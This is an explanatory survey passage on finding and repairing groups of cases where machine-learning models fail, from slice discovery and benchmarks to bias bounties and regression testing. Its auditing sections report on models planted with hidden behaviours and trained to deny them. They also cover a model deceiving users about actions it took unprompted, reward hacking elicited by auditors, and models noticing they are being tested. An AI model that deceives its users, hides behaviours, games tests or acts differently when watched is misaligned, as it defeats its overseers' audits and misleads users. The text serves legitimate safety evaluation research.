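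Yu and colleagues make the trade explicit in a method called MCSD. It links each case to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on case $i$, let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if case $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be a weight from 0 to 1 for how fully case $i$ belongs to the slice. With $n$ cases and a slice that may contain at most a share $\alpha$ of them, MCSD chooses the weights that maximise

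$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j} w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i\le\alpha n.$$

The first sum rewards failures and the second rewards links inside the slice. Suppose the slice may contain ten photographs, and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct answer. Ten failures with no links between them score 10. Ten photographs of blond men, seven of which the model gets wrong, score $7+40\lambda$ if each has four of the others among its nearest neighbours. The coherent set scores higher when $\lambda$ is above 0.075.

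Counting links measures a category's coherence better than calculating the variance of its embeddings. When Yu and colleagues narrowed a category in a collection of celebrity photographs, for example from blond people to blond men, the links always became denser. The variance sometimes rose, even though the narrower category was plainly more coherent.

Researchers usually score such methods by planting slices and checking whether the methods recover them. The benchmark dcbench has 886 test settings, each with a small image classifier and a known slice on which it does badly. The usual score is *precision at 10*, the share of a method's ten top-ranked cases that belong to the planted slice. Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with three clustering methods, including PlaneSpot, on slices caused by a misleading correlation in the training data, slices of rare kinds of image, and slices containing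 wrong labels.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare kind of image | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD is clearly the best of the four, but on slices caused by a misleading correlation, more than half of its top cases come from outside the slice. The score doesn't measure how much of the slice a method finds, so a method that found only ten of a slice's thousand cases would score 100% if those ten were its top cases. It would also count a real slice that nobody planted as a mistake.

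The celebrity photographs show the trade-off between error and coherence. A classifier recognised 76.4% of the blond people overall, but its accuracy was 26.3% on the slice that Spotlight found and 33.8% on the slice that MCSD found. The MCSD slice was much more coherent, and every photograph in a sample from it showed a man. Most developers would prefer the MCSD slice because "blond men" is a group they can act on.

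Yu and colleagues also ran MCSD on a classifier of toxic comments. The classifier caught 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice that MCSD found. They asked ChatGPT how ten comments from the slice differed from ten others, and it described those from the slice as detailed discussions that criticised conservatism and defended marginalised groups. The researchers read the comments and broadly agreed, but ten comments is a small sample to base a description on.

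### Starting from concepts or hypotheses

An embedding does not show why a model failed. Konforti and colleagues get closer to the cause with a three-step method that uses *concept bottleneck models*. These classifiers first estimate human-named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the class, such as "melanoma", from those estimates alone.

1. For each misclassified case, switch each concept on and off and measure how far the predicted class probabilities move. Keep the concepts that matter most for each class.
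2. Cluster the misclassified cases by the model's estimates of those concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the estimated ones.
3. Switch the concepts on and off again to see which ones most affect whether a case belongs to its cluster. These concepts become the slice's description.

The description therefore comes from the model's own computation, whereas Domino's comes from a second model that has no information about the classifier. However, the method needs a concept bottleneck model, and ordinary language models are not built that way.

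It also clusters only the failures. If dark skin defines a cluster that contains 30% of the failures, and 30% of all patients have dark skin, the model fails no more often on them than on anyone else. A developer has to look at the correct predictions too to find out whether a group has a higher failure rate. Konforti and colleagues save people time by ranking the clusters so that they can start with the most informative, but they rank very small clusters lower, which pushes rare failures towards the bottom of the list.

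A language model can also propose descriptions of slices before anyone looks for them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that locate objects in photographs. It takes some hypotheses from a language model's general knowledge, for example that a system might miss "a bicycle lying on the ground" or "a bicycle at night", and others from patterns in captions of the photographs. A vision-language model then estimates the probability that each description fits each object.

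If a hypothesis is right, failures should become more common as objects fit it better. GH-ESD sorts the objects with a fit above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. Some windows may contain as few as five objects, and comparing many slopes makes it more likely that one exceeds 0.2 by chance. A hypothesis that passes therefore still needs a test on fresh data.

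Three vision researchers built a benchmark by studying the errors of five models and defining 42 kinds of failure, or slices. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On object detection, the slice discovery method GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best rival. It would probably do worse on real data, which also contain scattered errors that belong to no slice. The benchmark removes those errors by replacing the models' predictions with correct answers everywhere outside the 42 slices.

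### How people misread slices

Researchers often treated a slice as a success if someone could describe it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether such descriptions were true. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. Each set came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the detector's failures. The researchers then gathered photographs that matched each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

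The students wrote 180 descriptions, and the researchers found enough photographs to check 136. The share of correct descriptions was 35% for random failures, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino was significantly better than random failures.

Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. For the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

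Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods cause the problem by selecting failures. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of trains in any weather, and the data include 1,000 photographs of trains in snow. It will miss about 100 of them. If a method shows someone 20 of those 100, they could conclude that the detector fails in snow, because it failed on every photograph they saw, even though it is just as accurate in snow as in other weather.

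The study was small and used a simple detector, but the same selection happens with text. A developer who reads 20 failed conversations about tax law may conclude that the model is bad at tax law without seeing any of the thousands that went well. Several students asked for more photographs to test their descriptions. Most tools retrieve cases that support a person's description, so Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people cases that contradict it.

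### Finding slices in text

Failures are harder to find in free text because it is often unclear what counts as an error. Tjuatja and Neubig avoid this problem by comparing two language models on existing text. Their method, BehaviorBox, records the probability each model gives to each word based on the words before it, then looks for kinds of words that one model predicts better than the other.

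1. Turn each word in its context into an embedding of 768 numbers, and append the two probabilities.
2. Enlarge the two probabilities until they make up 70% of the total magnitude. Otherwise the 768 other numbers would swamp them.
3. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that has to reconstruct these numbers from a few active features. It has 3,000 features, of which about 50 are active for a typical word.
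4. For each feature, collect up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly, and drop the feature if the two models' probabilities hardly differ on them.
5. Have a language model describe each set of words, or reject it as incoherent, and then check the description in a second pass. The researchers correct or discard what is still wrong.

The 70% in step 2 controls the trade-off between performance and coherence. Raising it to 80% made the words in a set more alike in how the two models performed on them, but the share of features that never activated rose from 4.5% to 20.7%. At 90%, that share was 60.5%. When the probabilities had too much weight, features often grouped words that shared only a large gap between the models.

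Tjuatja and Neubig ran BehaviorBox on about 80 million words with small models that are now old. The chat version of Llama 2 7B is much worse overall at predicting ordinary text than the original, with a *perplexity* (lower is better) of 13.9 compared with 9.9. Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 slices, including "were" in phrases like "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B had almost identical perplexities, but comparing models from these two families produced the most slices.

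Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether the slices predict what the models write. They picked eight strings, such as tabs and "https", and generated 500 texts with each of two larger models. Six of the eight appeared significantly more often in texts from the model the slices predicted. The list of slices is incomplete, since running the method again with a different random seed gave a partly different list. They suggest combining several runs.

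A developer could use BehaviorBox to see what changed between two versions of a model. Many of the differences will be trivial, such as tabs in digitised novels, and how easily a model predicts a word has no direct connection with safety. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) charts failures across benchmarks by type of mistake, such as misinterpreting the specification, which is closer to what developers usually want to know. This helps developers compare versions, but a type of mistake is not a group in the sense used here, because nobody can tell that a response belongs to it until somebody has marked the response wrong.

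Zhang, Wald and colleagues have a person help search for failing slices. The person first marks a few cases that seem to show the same mistake. The software trains a classifier to recognise the slice, then has the person decide whether the case with the most uncertain classification belongs to it. The software then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

The test used a collection of online comments and the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B. The slices were categories already marked in the data, such as comments about women or Christians, and comments that drew a "disagree" reaction from readers. On the "disagree" slice, a neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels (2%). A simpler classifier that used sparse autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels (8%). Requesting labels for uncertain cases worked better than requesting them for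 random or deliberately varied ones. Slices with telltale words were easier to identify, and a few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians.

These figures are probably optimistic. They are the best test results for each setup, and the neural network needed careful tuning. Accuracy also depends on how common the slice is. If a slice contains 15% of the cases, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. More importantly, the researchers knew the slices in advance, so the experiment shows that a person who has noticed a pattern can mark out the rest of it with little effort, but not that the software would lead anyone to a pattern they had missed.

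### Generating cases that no dataset contains

All the methods so far need a dataset that already contains the slice. A generative model can be tested on any prompt, so a search can generate its own test cases. *FAILURE ATLAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text-to-image models. It combined 758 entities, such as "dog", with 437 attributes, such as "jumping", into about 7.4 million possible prompts with up to two attributes each.

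The search starts with single entities. For each prompt, the image model draws 25 pictures, and a vision-language model picks the closest description of each from a list of similar options. If fewer than 80% of the answers are right, the prompt becomes an error slice and the search skips every longer version of it. For example, if the image model fails on "a dog", the search doesn't test "a jumping dog". This pruning keeps the search manageable and leaves the simplest description of each failure. A small predictor, trained on the results so far, picks the prompts most likely to fail next, which roughly doubled the speed of discovery.

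The search tested 439,467 prompts on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recorded 247,430 slices. It recorded 439,942 slices for the newer SDXL Turbo, even though that model is not worse. SDXL Turbo failed on 12.0% of single entities, compared with 21.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the search skipped fewer longer prompts and had more chances to find failures among them. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the totals.

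Many slices near the threshold must have passed or failed by chance. If a model draws an entity correctly 85% of the time, it has about a 16% chance of failing by getting fewer than 20 of 25 pictures right. If it succeeds only 70% of the time, it has a 19% chance of passing. Both figures assume that the vision-language model judges every picture correctly.

### Auditing agents

A grid of entities and attributes can't cover everything an assistant with tools might do over a long conversation. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to explore this behaviour automatically. A person writes a *seed instruction*, a short outline of a situation to try. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools, the model under test responds over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or helping with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude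 model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seed instructions, 70 of them new. Two auditors ran every seed on each model, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, then among the newest models, did best, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users about actions it had taken on its own initiative. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many seeds could elicit a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary, so a Petri score is not a failure rate for any population of users.

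A related tool, Bloom, measures one behaviour in depth. A researcher names the behaviour, and the software generates scenarios and estimates how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) found in *Bloom* that the tool's scores correlated strongly with their own labels, but the estimated frequency applies only to the generated scenarios.

Models can also easily recognise simulated conversations as tests. Version 2.0 added more realistic seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. These changes reduced how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. They also led several models to take less unprompted initiative, probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become too subtle for the models to detect. A lower score can therefore mean that a model did not detect the opportunity to misbehave.

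Petri 3.0, which Anthropic has handed over to the non-profit Meridian Labs, has an add-on that runs the tested model with the software and system prompt it would have in real use. A newer technique has the tested model comment on drafts of the auditor's messages so that the auditor can make them more realistic. This tripled how often three of four models mistook an audit for the real conversation when shown it beside a genuine transcript. The rate stayed below 50%, the level expected if the models could not tell the two apart. Using the same computing power for more turns and branches drew out more bad behaviour, but the audits were less realistic.

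### How much an agent finds

Auditing agents can be tested on planted behaviours, much as slice discovery methods are tested on planted slices. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

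The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 30.9% with access to Petri transcripts made from the default seeds. With the transcripts, it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but an animal welfare agenda in 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the weak overall result to the seeds, many of which set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage and so are unlikely to reveal a model's views about animals.

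The best tool raised success to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Much of the gain came from models trained on documents describing their planted behaviour. There was almost no gain on models trained on example conversations with the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour is more like an accidental flaw. A more capable investigator would probably find more of both kinds.

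The auditor's instructions also matter. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on coding tasks with two auditors and two tested models, and varied the background material they gave the auditor. Reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairings when the auditor received transcripts of the model's past behaviour and the abstract of the benchmark they came from, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. The abstract alone produced most of the rise, although the researchers had expected the transcripts to help. The abstract probably helped because it described how to elicit reward hacking, by setting a coding task that has no honest solution.

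Giving the auditor a real codebase instead lowered the reward-hacking scores in the two pairings where reward hacking was initially common, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests. Each average came from only about 20 conversations, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A team that happened to supply the codebase would have concluded that these models rarely reward hack.

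Slater and colleagues also found that an auditor model's safeguards can restrict the search. When they used GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor to test whether a model complied with harmful requests, a filter flagged its work as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked it, except when it had the codebase.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

A search that finds no failures proves nothing about cases outside its search space. Chen and colleagues tested all 758 entities on their list, so a pass for "dog" is evidence about dogs, but not about dogs with three attributes. Their results also provide no evidence about the Eiffel Tower, because the list deliberately leaves out proper names.

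Most methods cannot rule out further failing slices, even within the space they search. BehaviorBox finds different slices with different random seeds, so any single run must miss some. A clustering method can also miss a slice because its embedding does not capture what triggers the mistake. Suppose a model misjudges which of two cities is further north when the colder city is the more southern one. Questions comparing the cities' latitudes will lie close together whether or not the colder city is further north, so the failures will be scattered among the correct answers.

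An audit with a weak agnostic learner supports a stronger conclusion than slice discovery does, because finding nothing is evidence about every group in the class. No slice discovery method described here has a theorem that supports this inference. But slice discovery can search descriptions as loose as "the model defers to users too readily", for which no one has defined a class of groups.

Without a theorem, a developer can at least measure how often a search misses flaws that exist. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour like those Sheshadri and colleagues planted, and a search detects such behaviours 58% of the time with no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, there is still about a 30% chance that the model has the behaviour. Even that figure assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

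## Confirming and repairing a discovered slice

When a search turns up a slice that seems to fail unusually often, the developer has to confirm that it does, then fix it without breaking something else. The search results alone are weak evidence of a real problem, because a search picks out the slices that look worst, and some of them look bad only by chance.

Suppose a search measures 10,000 independent slices with 200 cases each, and the model truly fails 5% of the time in every one. The measured failure rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 10,000 will usually be about 12%. If the developer then draws 200 fresh cases from that slice, the expected failure rate is 5% again.

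The same effect exaggerates real problems. A slice with a true failure rate of 8% is more likely to top the list if its sample happens to show 12%. If the developer then attempts a repair and tests the slice on new cases, the measured rate will probably fall even if the repair did nothing. The developer therefore needs fresh data to measure the failure rate before the repair as well as after it.

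### What confirmation costs

The simplest remedy is to set some labelled cases aside before the search and use them only to test the slice it finds, though this leaves fewer cases for the search. About 150 fresh cases from the slice are enough to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 5% one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real problem.

A developer who tests all 10,000 slices on the same data needs stronger evidence for each. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, which lowers it from 5% to 0.0005% per slice. Detecting the same difference then takes about 590 cases per slice. With 200 cases, a slice would need to have at least 27 failures to trigger an alarm, and a slice with a true failure rate of 10% would have that many less than one time in ten.

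The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is more lenient, because it allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged slices. The developer calculates a p-value for each slice, which is the probability that a slice with the ordinary failure rate would show at least as many failures by chance. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ where the p-value is at most $0.05\,k/10{,}000$, and flags the first $k$ slices. If 100 slices qualify, the cut-off is a p-value of 0.05%, and reaching it takes about 380 cases per slice. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that when no group is really failing, every flag is false, so the procedure limits the chance of flagging anything at all.

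Overlapping groups are harder to test because their p-values are related. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that the procedure still works in large samples with yes/no outcomes, however the groups overlap. For infinitely many groups, it recommends combining the two remedies by training a regression tree on one part of the data, treating each leaf as a group, and testing only those leaves on the other part. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also covers tests against a chosen tolerance. These are usually more useful than tests for any difference, since with enough data almost every group differs detectably from the average.

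### Using the same held-out data repeatedly

These corrections assume that the developer chose the tests before seeing any results on the held-out data. In practice, the developer tests a slice, repairs the model, searches again and returns to the same held-out cases. Each new test then depends on earlier results, and information about the held-out data leaks into the search.

Reusing held-out responses can greatly inflate measured accuracy. Suppose 1,000 held-out responses are safe or unsafe at random, and a developer uses them to test 1,000 rules that also guess at random. The best rule will score about 55%. The developer then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of them all. The vote will score about 79% on the held-out responses but 50% on new ones. Correcting for 1,001 tests would not catch this, because the vote was built from the results of the other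 1,000.

Multicalibration inherently has this problem because every patch changes the sets to be checked next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues put a "guess-and-check" step between the algorithm and the sample, since drawing a fresh sample for each patch would have taken far more data.

1. The algorithm submits a set of cases, the average score it currently gives them and a tolerance.
2. If that average is close to the observed rate, the reply is only that the guess is close enough.
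3. If it is far off, the reply is an estimate of the rate, with some random noise in the process.

Only the replies that contain an estimate reveal much about the sample, and there cannot be many of them, because each leads to a patch that lowers the squared error. The noise makes the whole exchange *differentially private*, a standard from research on protecting personal data. Under this standard, changing any one record in the sample would hardly change the probability of any sequence of replies. An algorithm that depends so little on each record cannot fit the sample's quirks, so its results also hold for the population.

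The private method needs far less data than drawing a fresh sample for every patch, but it still needs a lot. Suppose the calibration error and score spacing are both 0.1, and each group makes up at least 1% of the population. Ignoring constants and logarithms, fresh samples would require about a trillion cases in total, while the private method needs about 300 million. If all the questions were fixed in advance, a million would be enough. The newer online algorithms avoid the problem because they pass through the sample only once.

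### Bias bounties

Software companies pay outsiders "bug bounties" for finding security flaws. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, adapt this idea to finding groups that a model serves badly. Anyone may submit a function $g$ that picks out a group, together with a model $h$ that does better on that group than the existing model. Neither has to come from a class fixed in advance, so people can submit groups they thought of only after deployment.

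The function and the better model are both necessary. Anyone can collect 50 failures from a good model, so the group must be defined by a function, which can be tested on cases its author has never seen. Requiring a better model excludes groups such as blurry photographs, on which no model could do well.

Let $\mu$ be the group's mass and $\Delta$ the amount by which $h$ lowers its average loss. The software measures $\mu\Delta$ on held-out data and accepts the submission if the result is at least $3\epsilon/4$, where the organiser has chosen $\epsilon$ beforehand. The submitter learns only whether it passed. With

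$$n\ge\frac{65\ln(2U/\delta)}{\epsilon^3}$$

held-out cases, the verdicts on up to $U$ submissions are all reliable with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every accepted repair then has a true $\mu\Delta$ of at least $\epsilon/2$, and every rejected one has less than $\epsilon$.

This holds however complicated the submissions are and however people use earlier verdicts. A submission can depend on the held-out data only through those verdicts, and few of the verdicts can be acceptances. The number of possible verdict sequences therefore grows roughly as $U^{2/\epsilon}$ instead of $2^U$, and the proof covers all of them. Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the number of held-out cases needed by about two thirds.

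The patch uses $h$ for members of the group and the existing model for everyone else. The overall loss falls by $\mu\Delta$, so each accepted repair lowers it by at least $\epsilon/2$. Since loss cannot fall below zero, a model that starts with loss $\ell_0$ can receive at most $2\ell_0/\epsilon$ repairs. An organiser who pays in proportion to $\mu\Delta$ can also calculate the largest possible total payout in advance.

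Rare groups remain a problem. The assistant in the earlier dosage example failed 1.6% of the time overall, and 60% of the time in the 1% of conversations about doses. A perfect repair for that group has a $\mu\Delta$ of 0.006, so the organiser needs an $\epsilon$ of 0.006 or less to be sure of accepting it. At that value the assistant can receive at most five repairs, but for a million submissions and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 5 billion held-out cases. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that adding noise to the check would reduce this number by a factor of $\sqrt{1/\epsilon}$, or about 13 here, which still leaves hundreds of millions. For a group this rare, testing the repair on cases collected from the group itself requires far fewer.

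### Keeping earlier repairs

A later repair can undo an earlier one when groups overlap. Suppose an accepted repair has brought the failure rate for Spanish responses down to 5%. Somebody then submits a new model for medical responses. The new model cuts failures from 20% to 2% on medical responses in other languages, but raises them from 5% to 25% on Spanish medical responses. If Spanish responses make up 30% of the total, medical responses 40% and the overlap 10%, the medical failure rate falls from 16.3% to 7.8%, so the submission passes, but the Spanish failure rate rises from 5% to 11.7%.

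Globus-Harris and colleagues prevent this by having the software make its own submissions. After each update, it pairs every group from an accepted repair with every earlier version of the model and checks whether any pair would be an improvement. In this case, the version from just before the medical update does better on Spanish responses, so the software uses that version for them again. The Spanish rate returns to 5%, and the medical rate falls further, to 2.8%. The software stores a pointer to the earlier version instead of a copy. These extra repairs count towards the same limit, so the process still ends.

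The guarantee is that no group in the list ends up more than $\epsilon/\mu$ above its lowest earlier loss. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.006, that limit is 2 percentage points for the Spanish responses but 60 points for the dosage conversations, which is too loose to protect them.

In experiments on US census data, the researchers introduced 11 demographic groups one at a time, and the software often had to make such repairs. A group had no protection until it was introduced. In a task that predicted incomes in Oregon, the error rate for Native Americans and related groups rose significantly after updates for young and middle-aged people.

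The researchers also ran a trial with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams cut its model's error rate from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 repairs. The first two, one for men and one for women, replaced the original model for everybody and produced nearly all the improvement. The other 13 reduced the error rate by 0.3 percentage points. Some of that reduction may be overfitting, because teams saw their held-out errors without the safeguards against reuse. Teams that combined their own ideas with automated searches did better than teams that relied on automation alone, which supports inviting people to take part.

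Bounties help with groups that are unnamed or outside any class the developer considered, but not with unsampled groups, because the software has no held-out cases on which to check a repair. If many people try and fail to reduce a group's high error rate, that suggests the developer needs better data about the group.

### Repairing a language model

A developer can apply the same patch to a language model by putting a classifier in front of it and sending prompts from the failing group to a specialised model. The classifier has to work from the prompt, since no response exists yet. Checking submissions also takes more work. With an ordinary classifier, the same held-out labels can be used to check every submission, but each new language model writes new responses that somebody has to judge. If an automated judge decides who gets paid, people have a reason to submit models that fool it.

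Developers more often fine-tune the whole model on the failing slice or rewrite the model's instructions. The proof for bounties then no longer applies, because it relies on the model's behaviour not changing outside the repaired group. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every request, so a repair for dosage questions could make it refuse harmless questions about chemistry. The developer has to retest the other slices after every change, which software engineers call *regression testing*.

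*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an AI agent that fixes reported faults in open-source Python projects. It used 500 of these faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and divided them into slices of 5 to 19. An evolutionary search chose slices in which the agent had behaved similarly, on ten measures from its logs, and had either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. The researchers then swapped the underlying model or edited the prompt, and compared each slice's failure rate before and after the change.

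| Change | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes improved the overall result, but each of those three made between 13% and 25% of the slices worse. A developer who looked only at the overall result would have missed this.

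Some of these regressions are probably due to chance. A slice counted as worse if it had even one more failure than before, and the search had deliberately grouped successes together. Suppose a slice contains five issues that the agent resolved, each with a true success rate of 90%. On a second attempt, the unchanged agent would fail at least one of them 41% of the time. Running the unchanged system twice would show how many regressions to expect from chance. The study also covers only coding, and none of the four changes was fine-tuning on a slice, so it is indirect evidence about that kind of repair.

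To save computing time, CASPER runs only one to four issues from each slice on the new version, then uses the results and logs to predict which slices have got worse, so that developers can examine the most likely ones first. Muse and colleagues scored the ranking on how early it placed the slices that had got worse, and it scored 7.7% to 49.5% higher than a random order. Those figures come from the best of twelve variants for each change, which is another selection effect. In some tests, the worst variant scored below a random order.

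Slices of 5 to 19 cases can suggest where to look, but they are too small to confirm moderate harm. If a developer has a list of 50 slices, each with a known failure rate of 5%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% in any given slice, a test with a Bonferroni correction needs about 340 cases per slice, or 17,000 in total for every proposed repair. The developer also needs to keep these cases out of training and replace them periodically, because choosing repairs by their results on the same cases gradually overfits to those cases. If a repair harms a listed slice, the developer can keep sending that slice's prompts to the old model, as the bounty software does.
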